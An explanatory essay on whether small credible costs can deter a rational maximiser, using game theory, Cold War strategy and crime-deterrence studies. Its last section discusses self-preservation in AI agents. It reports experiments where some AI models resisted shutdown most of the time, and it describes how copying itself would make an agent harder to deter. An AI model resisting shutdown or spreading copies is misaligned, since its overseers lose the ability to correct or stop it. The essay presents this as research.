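# Can a rational maximiser be deterred by small credible costs alone?

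## What the question asks and the concepts it needs

Deterrence is the attempt to stop an agent from acting by threatening to harm it if it does. Most of the theory dates from the decades after 1945, when strategists were trying to work out how to live with nuclear weapons, but the logic applies to any agents whose aims conflict, such as states, firms or drivers at a crossroads. Much of that literature deals with enormous threats between roughly equal powers. It is less clear whether deterrence works when a weak agent faces a strong one and can threaten only modest harm.

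Suppose a large state wants an island that belongs to a small neighbour. The small state could not hold the island for a day, but it has a few boats that could cut an undersea cable supplying some of the large state's electricity. Losing the cable would be expensive but far from ruinous. The small state announces that it will cut the cable if troops land. Is this threat enough to prevent an invasion?

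The balance of strength does not settle this. In 1956 the Western powers stayed out of Hungary while the Soviet Union crushed a revolt there. The economist Thomas Schelling argued in *The Art of Commitment* that the Soviet Union was strong enough, and likely enough to react, to make Hungary seem not worth the risk, "no matter who might get hurt worse". He denied that the Western powers held back because they thought the Soviet side stronger or expected to suffer more than it would in a war. The relevant comparison was between the harm to the West and what it stood to gain. Likewise, a cable can be a small part of everything the large state owns and still be worth more to it than one island.

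The tools for thinking about such cases come mostly from three people. Bernard Brodie, an American strategist, set the agenda within a year of Hiroshima. In *Implications for Military Policy*, Brodie (1946) wrote that the chief purpose of a military establishment had until then been to win wars, but that "from now on its chief purpose must be to avert them". Schelling made the subject a branch of bargaining. *An Essay on Bargaining* (Schelling, 1956) covered tacit bargaining between adversaries as well as open negotiation, and his later work treated the power to hurt as something to bargain with. Reinhard Selten, a German economist, supplied a test of which threats a rational opponent should believe. His idea of "subgame perfection", which Econlib dates to 1965, requires a rational choice at every point in a game, including points that the players may never reach.

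### The parties and what they maximise

The small state is the threatener, the agent that announces it will impose a cost if another agent does a certain thing. The large state is the target, the agent whose act the threatener wants to prevent. That act, here landing the troops, is the challenge. The status quo is the situation that continues if the target does not challenge, here with the island and the cable both staying as they are.

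Utility is a number for how good an outcome is by an agent's own goals. An agent that cannot be sure what an act will lead to can weight the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and add up the results. The sum is the act's expected utility:

$$EU(a) = \sum_o P(o \mid a)\, U(o)$$

Here $o$ runs over the outcomes that might follow act $a$. For example, the large state's utility in the status quo might be 0, with the island worth 3 to it and the cable 5. Landing then gives it 3 if the cable survives and 3 − 5 = −2 if the small state cuts it. If the large state puts the chance of cutting at 50 per cent, the expected utility of landing is 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × (−2) = 0.5, slightly better than the 0 from staying at home. If it puts the chance at 80 per cent, the expected utility of landing is −1.

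A maximiser always chooses the option with the highest expected utility by its own goals. Pride, anger and fear affect its choices only if its utilities already include them. Real governments are not much like this. *What Deters and Why* (2018), a RAND study of how to prevent aggression between states, warns against treating deterrence as an attempt to sway one rational calculation at one moment, because decisions for war emerge from a messy process that can last months or years. A maximiser's choice depends only on the calculation, by definition, which makes the problem easier to state exactly.

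Another of the study's points does apply here, namely that a deterrent step has value only through its effect on what the potential aggressor perceives. A maximiser acts on the probabilities it believes, so a cost it doesn't know about cannot restrain it, however certain that cost may be. Brodie likewise held that nuclear retaliation did not have to be certain, so long as the attacker believed there was a good chance of it.

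The threatener also has to say what counts as a challenge, which is hard. A landing by ten thousand troops clearly counts, but a survey party or a weather station with a few guards might not. Schelling called advancing by such small steps "salami tactics", and compared it to a child who, told not to go in the water, sits on the bank with bare feet in it, then stands up, then wades. If every step is too slight to set off the threatened response, the target may get most of what it wanted without ever doing anything that counts as a challenge.

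### Defence, denial and punishment

If the small state had a better army, it could fight off the landing, which would be defence rather than deterrence. Schelling's *The Diplomacy of Violence* distinguishes between fending off an assault and making someone afraid to assault you. Forcible action works against weeds and floods as well as armies, but a threat requires someone with something to lose. The political scientist Glenn Snyder, quoted in Yamashita's *Glenn Snyder's Deterrence Theory and NATO's Deterrence Strategy during the Cold War*, drew the same contrast by saying that deterrence works on the enemy's intentions, while defence reduces the enemy's capability to do damage.

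Good defences can also deter, because an attacker that expects to fail may not try. Deterrence by denial lowers the expected utility of a challenge by making it less likely to succeed, and deterrence by punishment lowers it by threatening a cost in response. Suppose a garrison gives the landing only an even chance of success, and a failed landing would cost the large state 4. Landing is then worth 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × (−4) = −0.5, so the large state stays at home even without a threat to the cable. Cutting the cable is pure punishment, because it does nothing to save the island.

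Snyder conceded that no absolutely sharp line separates the two kinds of threat. The soldiers lost in a failed landing are a cost as well as a sign of failure, and if the cable also powered the base from which the troops sailed, cutting it would hinder the invasion. But the two tend to have different weaknesses. Yamashita, drawing on Snyder's work of 1959, rates punishment as more damaging but less likely to follow, and its damage as harder to estimate in advance. That ranking was meant for nuclear weapons, where the threatener hesitates because the punishment is so huge and invites the same in return. It is much less obvious that the ranking holds for a punishment as minor as a cut cable.

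### Deterrence and compellence

If the troops have already landed and the small state wants them to leave, it has to compel rather than deter. Schelling coined the word "compellence" in *The Art of Commitment* for threats meant to make an adversary do something, as opposed to threats meant to keep it from starting. To deter, the threatener prepares its threat and waits, and the punishment begins only if the target acts. To compel, it usually has to move first and keep up the pressure until the target gives way, so it must be able to bear its own action for as long as that takes. In June 1945, for example, French forces were occupying part of northern Italy against Allied plans. President Truman told de Gaulle that the French army would get no more American supplies until they withdrew, and they did.

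Compellence also needs a deadline, because without one the target can keep putting off compliance. It must also specify how much compliance is enough, since a demand to "go back", unlike "stop where you are", leaves open how far. Slantchev (2014), in *National Security Strategy*, illustrates the need for a deadline with the American ambassador Adlai Stevenson, who told the Soviets during the Cuban missile crisis that he was prepared to wait for their answer until hell froze over. Slantchev calls this bad strategy because the Soviets could have stalled until their missiles were ready. A small state that only wants to keep its island has none of these problems, which is one reason to ask whether small costs can deter before asking whether they can do anything more ambitious.

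Threats of either kind need an assurance. "One more step and I shoot" works only if stopping prevents the shot. In the island case, suppose the large state became convinced that the small one would cut the cable regardless. Staying at home would then be worth −5 and landing −2, so the threat would give the large state a reason to land.

### Solving the game from its last move

So far we have taken as given the large state's estimate of the chance that the small state cuts the cable. A rational large state would base that estimate on what the small state will want to do once the troops are ashore.

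To do so it needs the threatener's payoffs as well as its own. Let the small state also stand at 0 in the status quo. Losing the island costs it 6, and sending out the boats to cut the cable costs it a further 1. The game has two moves. The large state lands or stays at home, and if it lands, the small state cuts the cable or leaves it alone. That gives three possible endings, with the large state's payoff written first:

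- The large state stays at home: (0, 0).
- It lands and the small state leaves the cable alone: (3, −6).
- It lands and the small state cuts the cable: (−2, −7).

Backward induction means solving a game from its last move to its first, assuming a rational choice at each step. The small state moves last. By then the island is lost, and the small state must choose between −6 and −7, so it takes −6 and leaves the cable alone. The large state can foresee this, so it rules out the ending that would give it −2. It then compares 3 for landing with 0 for staying at home, and lands.

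In the same game, the threat can be part of a Nash equilibrium, the usual first standard of rational play, but it fails Selten's requirement of a rational choice at every point. Suppose the small state plans to cut the cable if troops land, and the large state plans to stay at home. These plans form a Nash equilibrium because neither state can do better by changing its own plan, given the other's. But the small state's plan does it no harm only because no troops land. After a landing, the small state would not want to cut the cable, so Selten's requirement rules out this equilibrium.

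The method can also show a threat working. Slantchev applies it to a simplified version of the Cuban crisis, in which the United States blockades the island and the Soviet Union must decide whether to run the blockade. If it did, the United States would rather fight than be seen to give way. The Soviet Union knows this, so it prefers not to run the blockade.

### Capable threats and credible threats

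In the island game, the cable threat fails even though the damage would be large enough to matter. Following Zagare's *Perfect Deterrence Theory*, a threat is capable if carrying it out would leave the target worse off than under the status quo, and credible if the threatener would prefer to carry it out once the challenge has happened. These definitions are narrower than ordinary usage. McCallion's *Grand Strategy* (2025), for instance, counts a threat as credible when the adversary perceives both the capability and the will to carry it out, which combines the two ideas. It also uses "capability" to mean having the means to act. The small state has the means, since it has boats, but whether its threat is capable in Zagare's sense depends on how the large state ranks the outcomes.

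Changing one number at a time shows that credibility and capability are independent. The threat becomes credible if the boats can haul up the cut cable and sell the copper for 2, because cutting then leaves the small state at −5, which is better than −6. The threat stops being capable if the cable is worth only 2 to the large state, since landing and losing the cable still yields 3 − 2 = 1.

| Cable's worth to the target | Threatener's payoff if it cuts (−6 if it does not) | Capable? | Credible? | Result |
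|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | −7 | Yes | No | Target lands, cable survives |
| 5 | −5 | Yes | Yes | Status quo |
| 2 | −5 | No | Yes | Target lands, threatener cuts the cable |
| 2 | −7 | No | No | Target lands, cable survives |

When the cable is worth 2 and the copper is worth selling, the small state's threat is sincere and the large state believes it, but the troops land anyway. Carrying out the threat would hurt the large state, but by less than it gains from the island. Zagare builds a longer game in which deterrence fails in the same way, because the defender would rather fight than concede but its opponent prefers the fight to the status quo. In his theory, deterrence always fails when the threat is not capable. Credibility is less closely tied to success, because once a game has a third move, the outcome also depends on whether the target is willing to keep fighting.

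None of these versions requires comparing the target's loss with the threatener's. Each party compares only the payoffs of its own options, and the two parties' payoffs need not be on the same scale. Slantchev therefore rejects the common claim that a credible threat must hurt the opponent more than it hurts the side carrying it out.

### Three questions in one

Whether a small credible cost can deter a maximiser depends first on whether the cost is large enough, given what the target would gain and how likely it thinks the cost is. It also depends on whether the threatener would really impose the cost. Calling the cost "credible" assumes that the threatener would, but someone has to establish that credibility. The two-move game covers both of these points but not a third, which is that a strong target usually has more than the two options the game gives it.

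The large state could, for example, sink the boats before it lands. In the version where the threat is both capable and credible, suppose that a raid on the harbour lowers the large state's payoff by 1. Its payoff is then 3 − 1 = 2 if the raid destroys every boat, and −3 if one boat escapes and cuts the cable. Raiding and then landing beats the status quo whenever the chance of destroying every boat is above 60 per cent, even though the threat itself has not changed. Schelling remarked that with enough military force a country may not need to bargain. A threat is a kind of bargain, and it deters the target only as long as getting rid of the threatener is too difficult or too damaging to the target.

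Brodie addressed this problem in 1946. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that built the atomic bomb, called it a weapon for aggressors. Brodie answered that this was true only if the attacker did not need to fear retaliation, and he made a guaranteed ability to retaliate after being hit the first step in any American security programme. For the small state, that step would mean keeping its boats where the large state cannot find them.

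## How large the cost must be

In the island game, the large state stops wanting to land once it thinks the chance of losing the cable is above 60 per cent. This threshold is the island's value to the state divided by the cable's value, or 3/5, and is a special case of a more general condition.

Let $s$ be the probability that a challenge succeeds and $G$ the target's gain if it does. Let $q$ be the probability that the threatener carries out its threat after a challenge, and $C$ the cost to the target when that happens. Both $G$ and $C$ are differences in utility from the status quo, which counts as 0. Then

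$$EU(\text{challenge}) = sG - qC$$

and a maximiser refrains when

$$qC > sG$$

The two probabilities are the target's own estimates. $C$ includes only losses as measured by the target's goals, so it may not include the target's destruction.

Suppose the gain is 100 and the target thinks the threatener will follow through 90 per cent of the time. If the challenge has a 2 per cent chance of success, its expected gain is 2, so any cost above 2/0.9, or about 2.2, will deter the target. If the chance is 90 per cent, the expected gain is 90 and the cost must exceed 90/0.9, or 100. A threatened cost of 10 is more than four times what the first case requires but only a tenth of what the second requires. The table gives the cost the threat must exceed when the gain is 100.

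| Chance that the challenge succeeds | Punishment certain | 90% likely | 50% likely | 10% likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2 | 2.2 | 4 | 20 |
| 30% | 30 | 33 | 60 | 300 |
| 90% | 90 | 100 | 180 | 900 |

A cost is small or large only relative to the expected gain. A maximiser weighs every cost, however small, whereas people often ignore costs that seem trivial. If a challenge offers an expected gain of 0.001, a 90 per cent chance of losing 0.002 is enough to deter the maximiser. No cost is large enough to deter it whatever the gain, although Cold War planners tried to put a figure on "unacceptable damage".

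The column for certain punishment gives the lower limit on the cost. Since $q$ cannot exceed 1, the cost must be greater than $sG$ however reliable the threatener is. For a maximiser with a 90 per cent chance of gaining 100, $sG$ is 90, so a threatener that can impose a cost of at most 10 cannot deter it, even if punishment is certain.

The low figures in the top row also depend on the threatener punishing failed challenges. Suppose the threatener responds only to successful challenges, and does so 90 per cent of the time. The target then incurs the cost with probability $0.9s$, so $s$ appears on both sides of the condition and cancels. The cost must now exceed 100/0.9, or about 111, even if success is very unlikely.

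Denial makes the threatener's task easier, because it lowers $s$ and may also add a loss if the attempt fails. Suppose the small state's garrison leaves the landing a 70 per cent chance of success, and a failed landing would leave the large state 4 worse off. Ignoring the threat to the cable, landing is then worth 0.7 × 3 − 0.3 × 4 = 0.9. The large state stays at home if it puts the chance of losing the cable above 18 per cent, compared with 60 per cent without the garrison.

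The condition assumes that the target keeps its gain even if the threatener punishes it. *Collective deterrence as a classification problem* (Aambø, 2026) instead models an attacker that gets its benefit $B$ only if no retaliation follows, and otherwise suffers $C$. It attacks only if the probability of retaliation is below $B/(B+C)$. With the island's numbers that is 3/8, so a 38 per cent chance of retaliation would be enough to deter it. A threatener that can take back the island as well as cut the cable needs much less credibility than one that can only cut the cable.

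Since $q$ is an estimate, the outcome can also depend on what the target knows. Mott, Grimsman and Paarporn (2026), in *Information Structure of Defection Decisions in a Colonel Blotto Model of Deterrence*, study attacking soldiers who desert if they think capture is too likely. In one of their examples, each side divides two soldiers between two battlefields, and both defenders happen to go to the left. An attacker who knows only the generals' overall strategies puts the chance of capture at 5/9. One who sees the deployments but not his own posting puts it at 1/2. One who also knows his posting faces certain capture on the left and none on the right. If soldiers desert whenever the chance exceeds 52 per cent, those who know only the strategies all desert, those who see the deployments but not their postings all attack, and those who know their postings attack only on the right. A threat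 that covers only some of the ways to challenge may therefore work on average but fail against a target that can find the gaps.

### What restraint is worth

The target may also lose something by challenging that has nothing to do with the threat. Call this benefit $R$. It is part of the status quo and ends when the target challenges, so the condition becomes

$$qC + R > sG$$

Suppose a maximiser that acts has a 90 per cent chance of gaining 100 and a 90 per cent chance of being punished. If it would also lose a benefit worth 50 by acting, the cost needed to deter it falls from 100 to about 44. If the benefit is worth more than 90, no threat is needed. In the island case, suppose the small state's pilots guide the large state's ships through a reef, a service worth 2, and would leave if troops landed. The chance of cutting the cable then needs to exceed only 20 per cent.

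Slantchev sees a strong case for improving the status quo for dissatisfied powers until destroying it is no longer in their interest. The drawback is that a promise has to be kept when it works, whereas a threat has to be carried out only if it fails. If the United States had offered the Soviet Union annual aid for leaving Western Europe alone, it would have had to keep paying, and the money might have strengthened the Soviet Union enough to attack. The benefit must also depend on restraint. If the large state could conquer the island and keep the pilots, their services would not protect the island.

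Punishing a target that has not challenged has the opposite effect. Let $w$ be the probability that the threatener imposes the cost by mistake although the target has held back. Restraint is then worth $-wC$, and without a benefit $R$ the condition is

$$(q - w)C > sG$$

A threatened cost restrains the target only to the extent that defiance makes the cost more likely than compliance does. Stigler (1974) makes the same point about courts in *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws*, arguing that convicting innocent people encourages crime.

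A threatener that tries to make retaliation more certain may therefore defeat its own purpose. Aambø studies coalitions that vote on whether to retaliate. Suppose each of four members votes for retaliation with probability 80 per cent after a real attack and 10 per cent without one. If one vote is enough, the coalition retaliates 99.8 per cent of the time after a real attack, but also 34 per cent of the time without one, a difference of about 65 percentage points. If three votes are needed, it retaliates 82 per cent of the time after an attack and 0.4 per cent without one, a difference of nearly 82 points. Requiring unanimity reduces the difference to 41 points. In simulations of four-member coalitions, Aambø found that a majority threshold usually gave the best balance on this measure.

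### Attitudes to risk

A threatener usually knows how much territory or money it can make a target lose, but not how much the loss would reduce the target's utility. That depends partly on the target's attitude to risk. Suppose an agent holds 1 unit of some resource and can gamble it, with a 1 per cent chance of ending up with 1,000 units and a 99 per cent chance of keeping only 0.5.

An agent with 1 unit is offered a gamble that would leave it with 1,000 units with probability 0.01 and 0.5 units with probability 0.99. If its utility equals the number of units it holds, the gamble's expected utility is 0.01 × 1,000 + 0.99 × 0.5 = 10.495, far more than the 1 it gets by refusing, so it accepts. If its utility is the natural logarithm of its holdings, every doubling adds the same amount of utility. The gamble's expected utility is then 0.01 × ln 1,000 + 0.99 × ln 0.5, or about −0.62. Refusing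 gives it ln 1 = 0, which is higher, so it refuses.

Both agents are maximisers, because the definition does not restrict the shape of the utility function. But the threat of losing half of everything deters the logarithmic agent far more than the linear one. The linear agent takes the gamble whenever the chance of winning exceeds about 0.05 per cent, while the logarithmic agent takes it only when the chance exceeds about 9 per cent.

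Risk aversion usually helps the threatener, because challenging is normally a gamble and the status quo is the safe option. But if the target expects the status quo to deteriorate, or thinks it might lose everything by waiting, restraint may be the riskier choice, so risk aversion can encourage a challenge.

### Very large stakes

With linear utility, a big enough prize outweighs any fixed cost. If a challenge has a one-in-a-million chance of success and a 90 per cent chance of losing 100, it is worthwhile once the prize exceeds 90 million. Logarithmic utility usually only raises the prize required. An agent with logarithmic utility would accept the gamble above once the prize exceeded $2^{99}$ units, about $6 \times 10^{29}$. But it would refuse a gamble at any prize if losing meant having nothing left, because the logarithm approaches minus infinity as holdings approach zero.

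A bound on utility removes the problem of unlimited prizes, but how easily a bounded maximiser can be deterred still depends heavily on how well it is already doing. Suppose an agent's utility can never fall below 0 or rise above 100. At 97 it can gain at most 3, so a 90 per cent chance of losing 3.4 is enough to deter even a challenge that is certain to succeed. At 10 it could gain 90 and can lose at most 10. If the threatener follows through 90 per cent of the time and the agent has more than a 10 per cent chance of reaching 100, no punishment is heavy enough to deter it.

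If utility is unbounded, or its bound is very high, whether a small cost deters may depend on probabilities that nobody can estimate well. Lowering the probability of a gain from one in a million to one in a billion cuts the expected gain a thousandfold, and a threatener is unlikely to know which of the two the target believes. Small costs are a more reliable deterrent when the possible gain is modest and both sides can roughly judge the odds.

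### Challenges of different sizes

A target can often choose how much to take, and a single penalty for every challenge then works badly. In Stigler's example, a thief who loses a hand for stealing $5 might as well steal $5,000. Stigler writes that "marginal costs are necessary to marginal deterrence", meaning that the penalty has to rise with the offence to discourage the offender from going further.

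Suppose the target could make a small, a medium or a large challenge, worth 5, 20 and 100, each certain to succeed. If the expected penalty is 9 for each, the net payoffs are −4, 11 and 91, so the threat deters only the small challenge. A fixed penalty never changes which challenge the target likes best, because it takes the same amount off each. The target would prefer the medium challenge to the large one only if the expected penalty for the large one were more than 80 higher.

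Stigler therefore wants expected penalties to rise with expected gains. They can rise through the probability of punishment as well as its size, since the state pursues serious offenders more persistently. A threatener that can impose only small penalties has less room to scale them. If it uses its whole capacity to punish on a survey party, it has nothing left to discourage a landing of ten thousand troops.

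If the threat covers only large steps, the target has a reason to divide its challenge into small ones, using Schelling's salami tactics. Slantchev imagines how the Soviet Union might have taken West Berlin this way. Military advisers arrive in East Germany, followed by tank brigades to train the East Germans. Incidents on the city's perimeter justify sending a division to keep order. Soviet forces close the corridor to the city, and East Germany offers to supply it while Soviet tanks keep everyone else out. The United States never faces an obvious invasion to which it could respond with nuclear war.

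American troops were in Europe partly to remove the Soviet option of a small attack. They were too few to win a land war, but in Slantchev's account the Soviets could have got past them only by attacking in strength, which would have left no doubt about what the Soviets were doing.

Small costs can work against salami tactics because each slice is also small. If the target divides a prize of 100 into 20 slices worth 5 each, a penalty of 6 that is sure to follow each slice makes every slice a net loss. But the threatener has to be able to repeat the penalty, and the small state can cut its neighbour's cable only once. If a one-off cost of 6 is all it can impose, a target that looks ahead will accept that cost on the first slice and take the other nineteen without penalty, for a net gain of 94. To deter that target, a one-off cost would have to exceed 100, the value of the whole series.

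The threatener might instead respond to slices at random. Stigler notes that if each offence carries a probability $p$ of conviction, the chance of at least one conviction in $n$ offences is $1-(1-p)^n$. A 5 per cent risk on each of 20 slices therefore gives a 64 per cent chance of at least one response. But a 5 per cent risk deters a slice worth 5 only if the punishment costs more than 100.

### Certainty against severity

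In the basic condition, only the product $qC$ matters. A 90 per cent chance of losing 10 and a 9 per cent chance of losing 100 both give an expected loss of 9. A threatener that lacks severe punishments should therefore be able to compensate by making punishment more likely, until $q$ reaches 1. Research on crime partly tests this by examining whether offenders respond more to the chance of punishment or to its size.

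Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, assumed that a person commits an offence if its expected utility exceeds what the same time and resources would yield elsewhere. If the offence brings income $Y$, and conviction has probability $p$ and costs $f$, its expected utility is

$$EU = p\,U(Y-f) + (1-p)\,U(Y)$$

Becker then considered raising the probability of conviction while lowering the punishment in proportion, which changes the risk but not the offender's expected income. A risk-averse offender responds more to severity, a risk-preferring one more to certainty, and a risk-neutral one equally to both. The logarithmic agent is risk-averse. If it holds 100 units, a 90 per cent chance of losing 10 lowers its expected utility by about 0.09, while a 10 per cent chance of losing 90 lowers it by about 0.23, although the expected loss is 9 units in both cases.

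Judges believed that the certainty of punishment influenced offenders more than its severity, and estimates for seven American felonies usually supported this view. Becker inferred from this that offenders like risk, at least over the range of punishments in question. According to FindLaw's reference article on the economics of crime, Brown and Reynolds showed in 1973 that the inference follows only if convicted offenders keep the income from the crime.

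Aambø's attacker also loses its gain $B$ if retaliation comes, so its expected payoff is $(1-q)B - qC$, where $q$ is the probability of retaliation and $C$ is its cost to the attacker. Raising $q$ by a tenth reduces this payoff by $0.1q(B+C)$, while raising $C$ by a tenth reduces it by only $0.1qC$. Even a risk-neutral maximiser would then respond more to the certainty of punishment than to its severity, because a higher chance of punishment is also a higher chance of losing the gain, which is a simpler explanation than a taste for risk.

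### What people respond to

Early estimates of deterrence were unreliable. In *Deterrence*, Nagin faults studies from the 1960s and 1970s that compared American states for not separating deterrence from the effect of keeping offenders locked up. The studies also could not show whether punishment was influencing crime or the reverse.

Nagin singles out five later studies of the threat of prison as convincing. The best evidence that small costs deter comes from a randomised trial among people who had not paid court-ordered fines. The imminent threat of even a short spell in jail gave them a powerful incentive to pay, which the researchers called "the miracle of the cells". Much heavier threats often did less. Under California's "three strikes" law, people with two serious convictions faced 25 years or more in prison for a third. Their arrest rate was about 20 per cent lower than that of people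 tried for a second serious offence but convicted of a lesser one. Longer federal sentences for gun crime in Richmond, Virginia, had no apparent effect. In Florida, offending barely fell when young people turned 18 and came under the harsher adult courts.

The fifth study, which used a national survey of young Americans, fits less well. Young men's estimates of the chance of jail for car theft rose by 5.2 percentage points when they reached the age at which adult courts took over, but there was no convincing change in the crimes they reported committing. The rise may have been too small to matter.

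Nagin concludes from this evidence that the certainty of apprehension deters more than the severity of punishment, and that lengthening an already long sentence adds little. Durlauf and Nagin report that studies consistently associate a greater police presence with less crime, though they call their policy conclusions tentative. *Perceptual Deterrence* (Tyler, 2024), a review of perceived risk, also ranks likelihood first, speed second and severity last.

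Some of this could hold for a maximiser too. Nagin points out that people may lose their reputation, friends or job because of an arrest, whatever the sentence. If most of the harm comes from being caught, catching offenders more often makes a large cost more likely, while a longer sentence increases only part of that cost.

Hawaii's probation experiment, HOPE, looks closer to a small credible cost. It began in 2004 with probationers who used drugs. A judge warned them that every violation would bring a sanction, typically a few days in jail, and most hearings took place within 72 hours. Hawken and Kleiman (2009), in *Managing Drug Involved Probationers with Swift and Certain Sanctions*, report that new participants took six random drug tests a month, compared with one scheduled test on ordinary probation. Judges at first varied the length of the jail terms, but longer terms did not reduce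 drug use more than shorter ones.

The results of the one-year randomised trial, as given by Bulman, in *Hawaii HOPE*, were impressive:

| Outcome after one year | HOPE | Ordinary probation |
|---|---|---|
| Positive drug tests | 13% | 46% |
| Missed probation appointments | 9% | 23% |
| New arrests | 21% | 47% |
| Probation revoked | 7% | 15% |

Hawken and Kleiman cautioned that other places might not manage the close coordination between courts, police and probation officers. A larger trial then randomly assigned more than 1,500 probationers in Arkansas, Massachusetts, Oregon and Texas to HOPE or ordinary probation. Lattimore, MacKenzie and colleagues (2016) found in *Outcome Findings from the HOPE Demonstration Field Experiment* that arrests were largely similar in the two groups, and two sites had more revocations under HOPE. CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department database of programme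 evaluations, lists an average of 0.50 new convictions for HOPE probationers and 0.3 for the others, a statistically significant difference.

Poor implementation doesn't seem to explain the failure. The final report, *Evaluation of the Honest Opportunity Probation With Enforcement Demonstration Field Experiment* (2018), rated implementation as good to excellent. After the replication, HOPE is weak evidence that small, certain punishments work broadly, even on people.

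HOPE is weaker still as evidence about maximisers. Hawken and Kleiman argued for HOPE on the grounds that crime attracts reckless and impulsive people, who respond better to an immediate mild punishment than to a distant severe one. A maximiser isn't impulsive, so unless its goals give less weight to later outcomes, the twentieth year of a sentence counts as much as the first, and long sentences should deter it better than they deter most offenders. Swift and certain sanctions also get no extra force from being vivid, and count for exactly their expected cost, $qC$.

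Human data can also mislead in the other direction, by making small costs look counterproductive. In *A Fine Is a Price* (2000), the economists Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini studied ten day-care centres in Haifa. After four weeks, six of the centres began fining parents 10 shekels for arriving more than ten minutes late to collect their children. Late arrivals rose to nearly twice their earlier level and stayed high after the centres dropped the fine.

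One explanation is that parents had felt guilty about keeping the teachers waiting, and came to see lateness as something they could buy. On this account, the fine removed guilt that had deterred them more than the fine did. A maximiser that feels no guilt would not react this way. But the parents may also have learned from the fine that nothing worse would happen to them, and a maximiser could learn the same thing. If the large state had vaguely feared a serious response to a landing, an announcement that the small state would cut one cable could reassure it.

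## What an agent indifferent to its own survival can lose

Death is usually the heaviest penalty anyone can threaten a person with, because most people want to live, whatever else they want. A maximiser need not value its own survival. If it doesn't, destruction matters to it only to the extent that its goals would be less fully achieved without it.

An agent indifferent to its own survival can still lose a great deal. In *The Basic AI Drives*, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2008) argued that goal-seeking machines of almost any design would develop certain tendencies, including self-protection. His standard example, which he developed further in *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), is a robot that values only winning games of chess. It can't win games while unplugged, so it has a reason to stop anyone from unplugging it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom generalised the idea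 in his "instrumental convergence" thesis, which holds that some things, such as survival, would help an agent achieve a wide range of goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents would probably pursue them.

Critics dispute how far an agent's goals give it reason to stay switched on. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, points out that an agent can have several goals, some of which, such as respecting what people want, may conflict with staying on. The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow, quoted in *The Veto Variable* (2026), puts the odds that an agent with unknown goals will choose what promotes its survival at no better than even. *The Veto Variable* relies on a narrower claim, that if a goal requires the agent to run for some time, shutting it down sooner logically leaves the goal less fulfilled.

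A threatener doesn't need to settle what most agents would want. It needs to know how much this target's goal depends on this target.

### What destruction costs

Let $V$ be the value of the agent's goal if the agent keeps running, and let $e$ be the share of that value that the world would achieve without it. Destruction then costs the agent

$$V - eV = (1-e)V$$

If $V$ is 100 and $e$ is 0.95, the loss is 5. Suppose the chess robot's goal counts games won by any copy of it, and 20 copies are each expected to win 5 games. Destroying one copy removes 5 of the 100 expected wins, whereas destroying a lone robot expected to win 100 games would remove all of them. Omohundro notes that the loss of any one copy becomes "less catastrophic" when there are many.

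If the gain is 100 and the chance of punishment is 90 per cent, a penalty of 5 deters a challenge with a 2 per cent chance of success, but not one with a 30 per cent chance.

This assumes that the agent's destruction leaves the gain intact. If the gain also depends on the agent, destruction takes away part of that too. Suppose the challenge is certain to succeed and the threatener is certain to destroy the agent afterwards. The agent ends up with $e(V+G)$, so it goes ahead if

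$$G > \frac{1-e}{e}V$$

If $e$ is 0.95, the agent would accept destruction for any gain above about 5.3, but if $e$ is 0.2, the gain would have to exceed 400.

Deterrence depends on the target's own estimate of $e$, which may be based on details the threatener might not know. If the robot's goal includes only games won by this particular machine, the copies are irrelevant and $e$ is 0. A replacement that plays equally well would bring $e$ close to 1, but a 30 per cent chance that its makers give the replacement a different goal would lower $e$ to about 0.7. Omohundro expects even copied systems to want to survive because of this kind of doubt, since each is surer of its own commitment to the goal than of anyone else's.

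Experiments on AI models offer a little evidence. In one that Thorstad describes, Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown. Three models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted between 88 and 95 per cent of the time. Rajamanoharan and Nanda later found that resistance disappeared in three leading models when they told the models that a more capable system would replace them. This is what we would expect if the models cared about the task and thought their successor would finish it. But resistance also disappeared when the researchers only explained how to comply with the shutdown, so clearer instructions may fully explain the change.

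An agent's goal might even do better if the agent is destroyed, in which case $e$ is above 1 and destruction is a benefit. Thorstad sets out a theorem by the philosopher Elliott Thornley that, under certain assumptions about rational preference, an agent will try to prevent its shutdown if it expects more from staying on, and to cause it if it expects more from being off. A martyr whose death would attract recruits is in the second position, so threatening to destroy such an agent gives it a reason to challenge. After the attacks of September 2001, the National Academies' *Discouraging Terrorism* warned that terrorists might welcome American retaliation because it could help them present themselves as victims and win over the uncommitted.

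### Threats to resources and results

Having copies makes an agent harder to hurt by destroying one machine, but the copies may all need the same electricity supply. The table compares two threats against the chess robot, assuming its wins are proportional to the electricity available.

| The robot's situation | Cost of destroying one robot | Cost of halving the power supply |
|---|---|---|
| One robot, no successor | 100 | 50 |
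| 20 copies sharing the power | 5 | 50 |
| Replacement ready, one win lost in the changeover | 1 | 50 |
| All the games already played | 0 | 0 |

In the last row, the robot has finished its work and no longer needs power or its own survival. Someone could still deter it by threatening to annul the results, provided its goal counts official wins.

The target can also raise $e$ before it challenges. Omohundro expects rational systems to store redundant copies of their data in different places. If copying is easy, a threat of destruction that works today may barely deter the target by the time it is ready to act. A threat to shared resources should remain effective for longer, because duplicating a power station is usually harder than duplicating a program.

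A threatener might instead demand that the agent change its goal. Omohundro's robot would resist any attempt to make it value checkers as well, because it would then play less chess. But he thinks defeated systems would accept new goals that preserved part of the old ones if the alternative was complete destruction. A lone robot told to spend half its time on checkers or be unplugged would agree, since it would keep 50 of its 100 wins instead of losing them all. Suppose the 100 wins were spread evenly over 20 copies, and a threatener demanded the same of all of them but could unplug only one. They would refuse, because they would still have 95 wins, compared with 50 if they agreed.

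### Holding a cause at risk

People who will die for a cause are the closest human equivalent to an agent indifferent to its own survival. After September 2001, many scholars and the American government held that deterrence could not work against terrorists because they seemed irrational, ready to die and impossible to find. In *Deterring Terrorism*, Trager and Zagorcheva (2005) argued that deterrence could work, because even people who do not fear death can fear for their cause.

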